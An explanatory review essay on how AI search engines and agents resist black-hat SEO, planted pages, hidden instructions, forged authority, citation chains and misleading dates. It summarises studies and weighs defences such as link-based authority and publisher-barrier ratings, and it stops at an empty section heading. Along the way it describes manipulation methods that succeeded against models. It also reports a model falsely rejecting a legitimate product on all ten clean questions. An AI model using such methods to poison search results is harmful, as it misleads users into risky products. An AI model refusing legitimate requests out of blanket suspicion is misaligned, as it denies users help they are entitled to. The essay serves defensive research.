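Black-hat search engine optimization means raising a page's ranking by breaking the search engine's rules. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, surveyed ten AI search products and tested nine of them: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source tools. To collect real spam that had already ranked on Google, they ran 11,800 searches there, saved the top 50 results for each, and used classifiers to pick out pages that relied on known tricks. This produced 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam site, 200 for each of five tricks. The tricks were hiding a promotion inside copied legitimate text, redirecting visitors from a reputable site, showing the search engine a different page from the one visitors see, stuffing a page with popular keywords, and building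 networks of poor sites that link to each other.

The team gave each query to each product three times and recorded where the spam site was filtered out. On average, 15.7% of the queries never led to a search. When a product did search, the spam site was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When the site did appear, the final answer left out the link 85.2% of the time. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 843 would reach a search, 15 would reach the model and two would end up as links in an answer. Overall, the products blocked 99.78% of attacks. Some products did worse than this average. On Komo, about 4.5% of attacks produced a link when the promotion was inside copied text.

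Much of this filtering had little to do with recognising spam, because ChatGPT skipped the search for 75.8% of the queries. In about seven out of ten of those cases, it treated the keywords as a statement rather than a question. In the rest, it refused on safety grounds, since many of the queries used terms for illegal goods. A question about weedkiller would probably trigger neither response.

The search stage also filtered out spam sites by accident, because most of these products reword the user's query. When the researchers put the reworded queries back into Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam site. But a legitimate page that ranked fortieth for the original wording would often disappear too. Perplexica, an open-source tool, let no spam sites through at this stage, but it was also one of two tools in which more than 60% of links were unreliable because the tool had made up addresses,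 which can't lead to a spam site.

Chen, Hong and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the answer linked to the site. They would count an answer that repeated a spam page's claim without the link as a block, and Nestaas and colleagues had already seen Bing leave out the page that had influenced its answer. The 99.78% figure is good evidence that old spam tricks rarely get a site linked in AI answers, but weaker evidence of how well these systems recognise a bad page.

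A count of ordinary search results is less reassuring. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, examined 8,933 top-ranked results for the sort of query that users type, and found that 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites with shallow text, heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. If bad results turn up independently, the chance that a search returning five pages includes at least one is:

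1 − 0.957^5 ≈ 20%

Many of these pages are probably useless rather than harmful. Still, Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 health questions with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases. They read those 46 and found that the answer had often shifted toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment after the search returned anecdotes or poor-quality sites that nobody had planted.

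### Newer manipulations

Older tricks were designed for older ranking systems, so Chen, Hong and colleagues tested seven manipulations aimed at AI search. They set up 450 blog sites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. Each manipulation was used on 50 sites, another 50 used the copied-text trick, and the last 50 were left untouched. They then asked AI search tools for recommendations based only on that domain. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the sites, which left seven tools.

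The copied-text trick had been among the most effective in the first test, but in this one, sites using it never made up more than 4% of those a product retrieved. Two of the new methods did far better. Sites that broke their text into shorter blocks got more than half of the recommendations from two of the products, compared with the 11% or so expected if the differences between the nine kinds of site had no effect. In four of the seven products, sites padded with likely rewordings of the query appeared in the search results more than twice as often as untouched sites.

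These figures are shares of successful attacks. They show which promotional pages beat other promotional pages, but they don't measure how often any of them would beat an honest page on the open web. The first method is also hard for a spam filter to target because short paragraphs break no rule and many good writers use them.

### What models do with planted pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues tested whether models filter out bad sources when the search engine has failed to. Their framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions that call for recommending a product or service, with 11 each on health, finance, legal problems and consumer software. For each question, they saved a list of ten real Google results and replaced either the top one or the top three with pages promoting an invented product or service. GPT-5.4-mini wrote these pages using the real results as examples, and people then edited out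 telltale signs such as repeated phrases and clustered dates.

Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six manipulations. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them manipulated. The models could search again, and a follow-up search on a sufficiently different topic went to live Google, which had no planted pages. An answer counted as an endorsement even if it came with a caveat such as "consult a professional". In the clean runs, no model endorsed an invented target. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models and the average for all 13.

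| Model | All six manipulations | Hidden instructions | Forged authority | Manufactured agreement | Authority plus citation chain | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 4.9 |
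| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 2.7 |
| Average of 13 | 13.4% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 2.2 |

In the citation chain, an official-looking page makes the claim, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both. The table leaves out false facts hidden in a page's code, which succeeded 2.4% of the time, and claims that appeared only in the search snippet, which succeeded 1.2%. Many of the models accepted false evidence when several pages supported it.

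The best result for the optimists comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given 264 manipulated lists and endorsed nothing. A model can therefore screen search results carefully, at least for pages like these. However, if the cases were independent, a model with a true failure rate of about 1% would still show no failures in 264 cases roughly one time in twenty.

General capability explains only part of the difference between models. Within a family, the larger model endorsed the target less often overall. But Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed it more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed in 23 cases that the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash got right, so switching to a larger model can introduce new mistakes.

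### How the resistant models differed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explicitly flagged some of the results as looking coordinated and then based its answer on the others, which is the behaviour described in the optimistic argument.

GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well, though it searched more than once in only 19% of cases. Chen, Ren and colleagues infer that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran nearly five searches per question, about a third of which reached clean live results, and was fooled 9.1% of the time. Models that searched more weren't reliably harder to fool, since Gemini 3 Flash searched more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the worst record of all.

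Relying on training should work well for a question about antivirus software, because the model has read about the established brands many times, but badly for anything too new or obscure to have appeared in the training text. The researchers' next experiment happened to test such a case.

### The price of suspicion

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal AI assistant, and users extend it with add-ons called skills. A bad skill is a worse recommendation than a bad weedkiller, because the user may install it and give it access to email or payroll. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for ten high-stakes tasks, first with clean search results and then with three planted pages promoting the same invented skill.

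With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a measured answer all ten times. Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and for eight it denied that OpenClaw, or a skill for it, was a legitimate option. This is false rejection, which means dismissing a legitimate source or product as fake or unsafe. With the planted pages, Claude again refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill all ten times and gave the command to install it.

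Claude's perfect resistance is less impressive here than in the main test because Claude rejected the real product along with the fake one, so it didn't tell them apart. GPT-5.4-mini also failed to tell them apart. Even false facts and instructions hidden in a page's code, which never worked on it in the main test, succeeded in all four OpenClaw cases where the team tried them.

The false rejections may be a narrow problem. Claude made none on three clean questions about Hermes Agent, a similar framework, or on eight about ordinary developer tools. When the team rewrote four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill only had to read information, for example to report flight prices instead of booking a flight, the false rejections stopped, though three of the four answers were still useless. GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptances were more widespread. It accepted 17 of 18 invented skills across OpenClaw,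 Hermes Agent and Anthropic's own skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, though the samples in all these tests are small.

### Answers that shift without an endorsement

A judge scored every SearchGEO answer from 0 to 1 to measure how far the attacks had moved it. An answer scored 0 if it matched a reference answer, 0.25 if it mentioned the attacker's target neutrally, and 1 if it recommended the target and repeated its claims as fact. The researchers then subtracted the score the same model received with clean results, and called a rise of at least 0.3 without an endorsement a "silent shift".

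They found 183 silent shifts among 2,973 answers that hadn't endorsed the target, or about 6%. The rate was 15.0% for the citation chain, 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for manufactured agreement. Some of these shifts are presumably chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Hidden instructions give a rough idea of how many, because they hardly ever produced an endorsement, yet 2.5% of the answers still moved by this much. The citation chain's rate is well above that, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.0% (eight shifts in 264 cases) is close to it.

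Asking a model to check its own answer may not catch the damage. On the consumer software questions, a separate auditor that didn't know about the attacks gave the corrupted answers an average credibility of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that wrote them gave 0.61. For answers that didn't endorse the target, the two scores differed by only 0.05.

### What SearchGEO's numbers assume

SearchGEO assumes that the seller has already reached the top of Google's results. This is difficult for a valuable question, so SearchGEO's success rates overstate the danger from a typical fake page.

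However, the fixed attacks may make the models look more resistant than they are. Every model saw the same pages, and nobody revised a page after a model rejected it. A real seller can keep testing new versions against an AI system, as Kong and colleagues did when they used ChatGPT's rankings to improve their product pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.0% result means that it resisted these pages, but a persistent attacker might find others that work.

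GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the planted pages, judged the answers, and was one of the models tested. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the two judges agreed on all of them. When Opus rewrote a sample of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results changed. A full second round of judging would be better, but GPT-5.4-mini's three roles are unlikely to explain the large gaps between models.

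In one study, 1.5% of spam pages reached the model, and in the other, models endorsed 13.4% of the pages they were given. Multiplying these rates gives an attack success rate of about 0.2%, but that estimate is unreliable because the studies tested different pages. Crude spam fails at the search stage, and the pages that fooled models looked like good search results. A page that stays on topic, seems authoritative and answers the question directly may both rank well and convince the model. If so, the two filters aren't independent, and multiplying their average rates understates the risk.

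### Why other tests found models easier to fool

Dong and colleagues report much higher rates. They ran 300 test cases on 17 models, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice and planted instructions. They added one unreliable page to the end of a list of five real results. In the simplest set-up, where software ran a single search and gave the results to the model, GPT-4.1-mini produced the unsafe answer 90.5% of the time. The lowest rate was 4.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could decide whether to search.

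Part of the gap arises because the team kept only cases that had already fooled Qwen3-8B, which removed the attacks that even a weak model would resist. The models tested were also older than SearchGEO's. In other ways the test was lenient, since there was only one bad page, it came last, and nobody had tried to make it especially persuasive.

*SafeSearch* also gives the best support for the idea that a model can overcome a bad source by searching more. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell from 90.5% to 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and to 57.4% in a deep-research design. When the model could decide when to stop, raising its search limit from three to nine left the rate at about 74%. When the researchers forced it to use every search, the rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. But the bad page appeared only in the first search, so every later search brought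 in clean results. On the web, the same seller's pages could appear again in later searches.

The team also had GPT-4.1-mini screen search results for unreliable pages as a separate task. It caught 44.2% of them, although it had repeated such pages' claims most of the time when answering questions. A model may therefore use a bad source even if it can recognise it as unreliable.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models answer health questions when they have only one document to read. On 27 general health questions, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time with no document and 98.7% with a helpful one. Its accuracy fell to 43.4% with a misleading page written by a person, and to 2.6% with a page that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

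Prior knowledge gave some protection. On 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, GPT-5 was right 31.1% of the time when given the same kind of page. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained models more carefully on pandemic misinformation than on questions such as whether toothpaste cures pimples.

Adding good evidence helped even more. When the user's question already leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of the general health questions correctly after reading only a page written to deceive. Adding one helpful document raised this to between 39% and 45%, depending on which document came first. GPT-4.1 often got every question right when it read eight helpful passages and two bad ones, but it was right about 4% of the time with eight of the deceptive passages and two helpful ones. It seems to have followed the balance of what it read, which leaves most of the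 filtering to the search engine.

The same study suggests that a ranking system can make that balance worse. The researchers had MonoT5, a model that sorts passages by relevance, choose the top ten for each question. For the general health questions, about 94% of the passages it chose came from the model-written false pages, which made up about 77% of the collection. MonoT5 lacks a commercial search engine's defences against spam, but false text that addresses the question directly can still score highly for relevance.

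### A more recent test

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests ten proprietary and open-source agents. The researchers mixed 770 pages about invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real web pages. The agents ran their own searches and chose which pages to open, so they might not see a planted page. The researchers calculated their main rates from the cases where an agent did see one. Each false claim came in three versions: a bare assertion, a passing mention in a natural-looking guide or review, and a claim with apparent support from ratings, certificates and user feedback.

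The agents became worse at recognising false evidence as it grew more elaborate. When they searched and opened pages themselves, instead of being given all the text at once, they were less likely to recommend an invented brand but no better at recognising false evidence. An agent may therefore avoid a fake product because it found better-known ones, which would give little protection in a market where every product is new.

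Bi and colleagues also tracked what agents did once they had begun to treat an invented brand as a serious candidate. Agents told to be cautious looked for independent evidence more often, but they seldom dropped the brand after looking.

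## What a domain's reputation shows about a page

An agent that looks for independent evidence still has to decide which pages to trust. The third view of AI search is that software can measure each source's authority and give the result to the model. Search engines have scored authority for decades. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google Search, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, recommends that AI search companies consider drawing more on popular and reputable sources, as traditional search engines do.

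### Authority from links

The best-known measure is PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998. It treats a link as an endorsement, and an endorsement counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score of its own. In its usual form, for a collection of n pages:

score of a page = 0.15/n + 0.85 × the sum, over every page that links to it, of (that page's score ÷ its number of outgoing links)

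Suppose the web has three pages. A university's lawn page and a gardening blog link to each other. A weedkiller shop links to the university, and nobody links to the shop. Then:

- shop = 0.05
- blog = 0.05 + 0.85 × university
- university = 0.05 + 0.85 × (blog + shop)

The solution is about 0.49 for the university, 0.46 for the blog and 0.05 for the shop. The shop gains nothing by linking to a respected page. The blog has only one incoming link, but it comes from the university, so the blog scores nearly as high.

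Now suppose somebody adds a link from the university's page to the shop. The shop's score rises to 0.26, about five times what it was, and the blog's falls to the same level. Anyone who can edit a respected page can therefore pass some of its authority to another site.

Modern search ranking is far more complex than this formula. Even so, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) argues that the old distinction between relevance and authority is still useful, because a page can closely match a question but have little authority, or the reverse.

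*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adapted PageRank to protect AI systems that read reports about computer attacks. These reports seldom link to each other, and one that cites another may do so to refute it. The researchers therefore had a language model compare similar documents and link a later one to an earlier one if the later one seemed to continue the same discussion. They lowered the scores of old documents and gave credit to authors whose earlier work had scored well. For each question, the system retrieves twice as many documents as it needs and keeps the higher-scoring half.

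On a standard set of questions, with one to five planted documents each, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15%. The team also tried five questions about hacking groups. In four, the best correct source scored at least 0.85, no planted document scored above 0.33, and the model answered correctly. In the fifth, the system retrieved only planted documents, none of which scored above 0.22. The model gave no answer, which is probably the best possible result in a data void.

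However, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the score. An attacker who knew about it could write the later documents as well as the earlier ones. The language model made some false connections between honest and planted documents, largely because the planted ones also contained true statements.

A score can also be based on a source's reliability. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates how reliable each source is. Reliability is closer than links to what a reader wants to know, but it is harder to measure.

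### How well models judge authority

A model may not need a separate score if it can already recognise an authoritative source. Two 2026 benchmarks, both called *AuthorityBench*, are relevant here. The first, by Yao, Zhang and Bi, tested whether five small and medium-sized open models could rank 10,000 web domains in the same order as PageRank.

The models ranked domains fairly well from their names alone. When the largest, Qwen3-32B, scored lists of ten domains, its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with PageRank's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When two domains were more than five points apart on a ten-level scale, four of the five models, each in its best set-up, picked the higher one at least 97% of the time. When the gap was less than two points, no model was right more than about 52% of the time from the names alone.

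Giving the models text from the page usually made their rankings worse. In list scoring, the text lowered Qwen3-32B's correlation from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to features such as fluency, which have little to do with a site's standing. The text did help with close pairs, where accuracy reached 84% in one case.

They then tested whether authority leads to better answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, including whether drinking water with meals dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. For each question, they collected ten real web pages, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. A model scored the pages by relevance, usefulness or authority, and the system kept the top three. To score authority, the model received only the page's address.

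| Model | All ten pages | Top three by relevance | Top three by usefulness | Top three by authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 48.3% | 71.8% |

This is the best evidence here for the third view. Without a filter, the five models did little better than guessing. Choosing pages by authority improved all five by 13 to 17 percentage points. Choosing by relevance made four worse, which fits the earlier finding that false text can be highly relevant.

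The test is small, though, and nobody was trying to beat the filter. The weak sources were mostly ordinary pages with wrong information, so their owners had no reason to use a more reputable site's address. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that PageRank can undervalue a specialist academic blog, or an official site that few others link to.

### Which sources models prefer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) do when two sources disagree. They took descriptions of fictional people, places and products from an existing dataset, so that the models couldn't already know the answers, and altered one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting descriptions. They attributed each description to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media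 account, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability the model gave to each answer.

The 13 models favoured governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a description with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made a slight difference.

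Giving extra weight to a civil registry or a local newspaper is a sensible default, but none of these institutions existed, and the models were responding to names that sounded like them. The preference was also fragile, since repeating a social media account's claim could make the models favour it over the government's.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict how it will behave. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when answering questions.

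Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) present the second AuthorityBench in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. They tested whether a citation changes how a model treats a single claim. Their 220,564 prompts combined true and false claims with real and made-up citations, in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They tested seven models, four of them on a sample of the prompts.

Adding any citation increased every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. Made-up citations raised error rates on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points, compared with true claims without a citation. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

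The models differed more on false claims. Made-up citations increased errors in the Gemma and Phi models, as one would expect if a citation lends a claim authority, but reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. These three may have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, true or false, rather than deferring to the citation's authority.

The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. Khurana and colleagues sorted publications into four levels, and error rates varied by at most 3.7 percentage points between levels, with no steady trend. A made-up citation to *Nature* had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal. The general-knowledge results need some caution because the "real" citations there came from papers on other subjects. They also didn't test web links, the usual form of citation in AI search.

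The three studies are compatible. Models can rank well-known domains when asked, and they favour broad types of institution when sources conflict, but they don't seem to give more weight to a citation from a better journal. A developer who wants a model to take a source's authority into account would do better to score the addresses in a separate step, as Yao and colleagues did.

### When a reputable site carries someone else's text

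All of these scores assume that a site's reputation is evidence of who wrote the page. This often holds for a laboratory's website, where the people who earned the reputation also control the text, but it fails when someone else can add text to the site.

The simplest case is a platform that lets anyone post. A Reddit comment appears on the same domain as the rest of Reddit, whoever wrote it. Companies sell posts that benefit from a platform's reputation. *GEOHunter* (2026) investigated a paid network that published promotional articles on three large Chinese platforms. The study linked 1,985 accounts to the network and inferred that they had placed 466,357 promotions. Across nine American and Chinese AI search systems, between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it.

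On eight of these systems, 52% of answers named the network's clients, compared with 68% for the leading brands in each category. These figures don't show how many of the mentions the network caused, because some clients may already have been well known. But the citation figures show that paid articles on popular platforms reach AI answers in large numbers.

Established publishers can also let other companies use their sites. Suppose a newspaper rents out a section called "Home and Garden", and a marketing firm fills it with weedkiller reviews. The reviews benefit from the thousands of links that the newspaper's reporters have earned for the site, although no reporter has read the reviews. Google calls this site reputation abuse and has prohibited it in its spam policies since 2024. The ban covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its existing search ranking, so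 an ordinary guest article can still be acceptable. Google's policy doesn't protect a system that searches another company's index or relies on its developer's list of trusted newspapers.

A site can also keep its reputation under a new owner. If the gardening blog in the PageRank example lets its domain expire and the weedkiller shop buys it, the shop gets a page with a score of 0.46 and keeps that score until the university removes its link. Carlini and colleagues showed that buying expired domains could give outsiders control over training data, and it can also give them a good position in search results. Google also prohibits this when the buyer's main purpose is to manipulate rankings. To enforce the rule, Google has to notice that the owner has changed, which may be difficult if the new owner keeps writing about gardening.

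### Imitating a reputable source

Someone who can't publish on a reputable site may imitate one. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) cites the "Doppelganger" operation, in which Russian propagandists built more than 700 fake news websites that copied the designs of real media outlets. Fraudsters copy online shops in the same way.

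A link-based score should catch many of these copies, because a new site has few incoming links however familiar it looks. A model that judges by name is easier to fool. Schuster and colleagues' models gave credit to nonexistent newspapers, and Yao and colleagues' models had trouble telling apart domains with similar scores. Because a look-alike address imitates the original, a model may give it the original's reputation.

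The easiest way to imitate a trusted source is to put signs of authority in the text, without faking the address. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that uses a single document to change the answer to a question. The document closely fits the question and claims the support of a suitable institution. Averaged across six models, the attack succeeded in 87.0%, 81.5% and 77.8% of cases on three sets of questions. It did better than two earlier single-document attacks.

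These figures overstate the current danger of an official tone. The document succeeded partly because it fit the question, the researchers put it directly into the collection that the system searched, and the models were older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' tests, newer models did much better against the pages posing as authorities.

Scoring a page's domain before the model reads the page protects well against text that claims someone else's approval. If an unknown shop's page says a national institute approves of it, the domain's score doesn't change. But scoring the domain doesn't protect against a forum post, a rented section of a reputable site, or an expired domain that someone new has registered, because in those cases the domain really has the reputation.

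### Rating how hard it is to place text

Mochizuki and Noguchi propose rating sources by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. They call this the content-injection barrier, an idea that also appears in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025). The barrier is low for open platforms and self-owned websites, where users or owners can publish what they like. It is medium for news organisations and companies with an editorial process, and high for universities and governments. Two AI systems classify each publisher from the page's address and the domain's registration record, and a person decides when the systems disagree.

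A post praising a weedkiller might appear on a famous gardening forum. PageRank would give the forum a high score, because the owners of thousands of sites have found it worth linking to. The forum's content-injection barrier is low, because anyone can open an account and post. Both ratings are accurate, but the barrier rating is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the weedkiller, because it shows that the weedkiller's maker could have written the post.

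The table applies both measures to this thread and four other imaginary pages.

| Page | Link-based authority | Difficulty of placing text |
|---|---|---|
| Post on a famous forum | High | Low |
| Marketing firm's review in a newspaper's rented section | High | Medium |
| Expired gardening blog that a shop has bought | High until the old links disappear | Low |
| New site that copies a newspaper's design | Low | Low |
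| Turf laboratory's page that few people link to | Low | High |

The content-injection barrier gives the more accurate rating for the forum post, the expired blog and the laboratory's page, if the classifiers identify the publisher correctly. Both measures give the copied newspaper a low rating. The barrier does poorly on the rented section because it rates the publisher as a whole, and the marketing firm never had to go through the newspaper's editors. Mochizuki and Noguchi acknowledge that their categories are coarse. The scale doesn't capture the different checks faced by a peer-reviewed paper and an unreviewed draft, or by articles in different newspapers.

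As with Biba's integrity levels, a high barrier to publishing doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone who knows a subject well may also write about it on a personal website, which gets the lowest rating.

In May 2026, the researchers used their scale on 3,861 answers about the positions of political parties in the United States and Japan. They treated a party's own website as a separate category, since it is the natural source for what the party says. The three AI systems chose very different sources:

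- GPT-5 took 67.2% of its US citations and 83.1% of its Japanese ones from the party's own site, and at most 0.1% from low-barrier sources.
- Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on medium-barrier sources, which made up 59.3% of its US citations and 37.1% of its Japanese ones.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash used the most low-barrier sources, at 12.9% in the US and 17.2% in Japan.

The user's politics made little difference to which sources the systems cited, but which party the question was about mattered much more. For questions about the Republican Party, which was in power, only 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations led to the party's own site. This may be partly because other people write so much about a ruling party.

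These figures show how exposed each system is, but Mochizuki and Noguchi didn't check whether anyone had planted text. They also found that a citation count can exaggerate a source's influence. Low-barrier sources received 17.2% of Gemini's citations in Japan but accounted for only 9.8% of the text in its answers. The results may not apply to shopping, because a weedkiller has no equivalent of a party's official policy page that a buyer could simply trust. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports a higher figure from an earlier study, which found that about 30% of citations in answers to political questions came from user-generated content.

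### The spam that reputation still excludes

People who favour reputation scores can accept all of these failures and still argue that the scores are worth using. Most bad pages are on cheap domains that nobody links to, rather than on university websites or in national newspapers, and a reputation filter removes them without evaluating their content.

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 pages about weedkillers are honest and 300 are misleading. Well-linked sites host 600 of the honest pages and 30 of the misleading ones. If a search system keeps only the pages on well-linked sites, the misleading share falls from 30% to about 5%, but it also loses 100 honest pages on obscure sites, perhaps including the turf laboratory's.

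That improvement lasts only while the sellers keep publishing where they do now. If the owners of the other 270 misleading pages start to post on well-linked platforms, the filter lets through 300 misleading pages and 600 honest ones, and the misleading share is 33%. Some sellers in the network that *GEOHunter* studied already publish on such platforms. Moving still carries a risk for them, because a platform can delete posts and close accounts, whereas nobody moderates a seller's own website. Reputation therefore works best when combined with some record of who wrote the individual page. *GEOHunter* similarly argues that defences need information about accounts and platforms as well as the text.

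### A test that could settle the question

Yao and colleagues checked whether answers were correct, and Mochizuki and Noguchi estimated who could write on each page, but neither study did both. For a better test, researchers could take a random sample of pages that AI systems have cited in answers about products, and record each site's link-based score and who was able to write the cited passage. Experts who couldn't see the source would then check the claims.

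The important comparison is between pages on high-scoring sites that are open or rented to outsiders and pages that the sites' own staff control. If the open and rented pages are as accurate as the staff-controlled ones, reputation is a good guide even when outsiders can post. If they are much less accurate, a system needs information about who wrote the page. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% would require about 435 pages in each group, which a university team or a search company could manage.

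Such a study would describe the web before sellers have responded to a new filter, so the researchers would need to repeat it some months after a search company started using the score. They would also need to test complete products, because a page's accuracy doesn't show what an AI system will do with it. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies on attacking and defending search and research agents, and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product.

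## What a recent date shows about a page

Even a site with a long-established reputation can have pages that are out of date. Prices, news and software instructions go out of date quickly. A command that works in one version of a program, for example, may fail in the next. Search engines therefore favour newer pages for some queries.

Old pages can do harm even when nobody has tampered with them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which established advice or rules changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. It tests models by giving them one outdated document on questions they had already answered correctly. With no instruction to trust the document, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and a small Qwen model 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5,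 a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. When the document was up to date, the models tested followed it at least 97% of the time, so their answers depend a good deal on which version the search finds.

### Where the date comes from

A page can have several dates, and they don't always agree.

| Source of the date | What it records | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Whatever date the page displays | The publisher |
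| Page metadata | Dates of publication and last change, written in the page's code | The publisher |
| Sitemap | The last change to each page, in a file that lists the site's pages for search engines | The publisher |
| Server header | The last change to the page, sent by the web server along with it | The publisher |
| First sighting | The day a crawler (a program that collects pages) first found the page | The search company or archive that runs the crawler |

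Changing the date on a page takes almost no effort. A seller can put today's date on a page written in 2019, and some website software updates the date automatically when anyone fixes a typo. In Spence's terms, a recent date doesn't separate honest publishers from dishonest ones, because both can add it equally easily. AuthChain, the single-document attack, used timestamps among its marks of authority. Sites that host other people's posts are a partial exception, since the platform usually sets the date, but anyone can repost old text to get a new date.

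Crawlers also record when they last fetched a page, which is easy to confuse with the page's age. If a crawler fetched a page from 2009 this morning, the recorded date is today's. Some commercial services that fetch web pages for other software supply this date, so it can become part of a model's input.

### Whether an irrelevant date changes the answer

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fetch dates mislead models. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked what was true on a particular day. In one example, the August 2024 version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question asked for his team on 16 July 2025. Each version came with its revision date, which was enough to answer the question,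 and a fetch date, which was irrelevant. One fetch date was the day in the question and the other was the day after. The researchers swapped the two fetch dates and changed nothing else.

In a test on 595 pages, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the older version of a page carried the fetch date that matched the question. Telling the models to ignore the fetch date barely helped. On a separate set of 128 pages, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, which could be chance. Without the pages, these two models answered at most 22% of the questions correctly, so memory doesn't explain why the fetch date affected them so little.

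The experiment shows that a meaningless date can mislead weaker models and has little effect on two of the strongest. The five open models tended to choose the version whose fetch date matched the question. When both dates were months later, swapping them made little difference, so the experiment doesn't show a preference for new text.

Two studies of models as judges come closer to measuring a preference for new text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models choose the better of two answers, one labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 label, and Gemini chose it 16 points more often. On creative writing, the differences were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar preference and reports that the judges rarely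 mentioned the date in their written explanations. Two models that did mention it still shifted by 37 and 32 points. So a developer can't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether a date influenced it. But the 75-year gap in *The Silent Judge* is far larger than most gaps between search results, and might affect a model more.

### How dates change a search ranking

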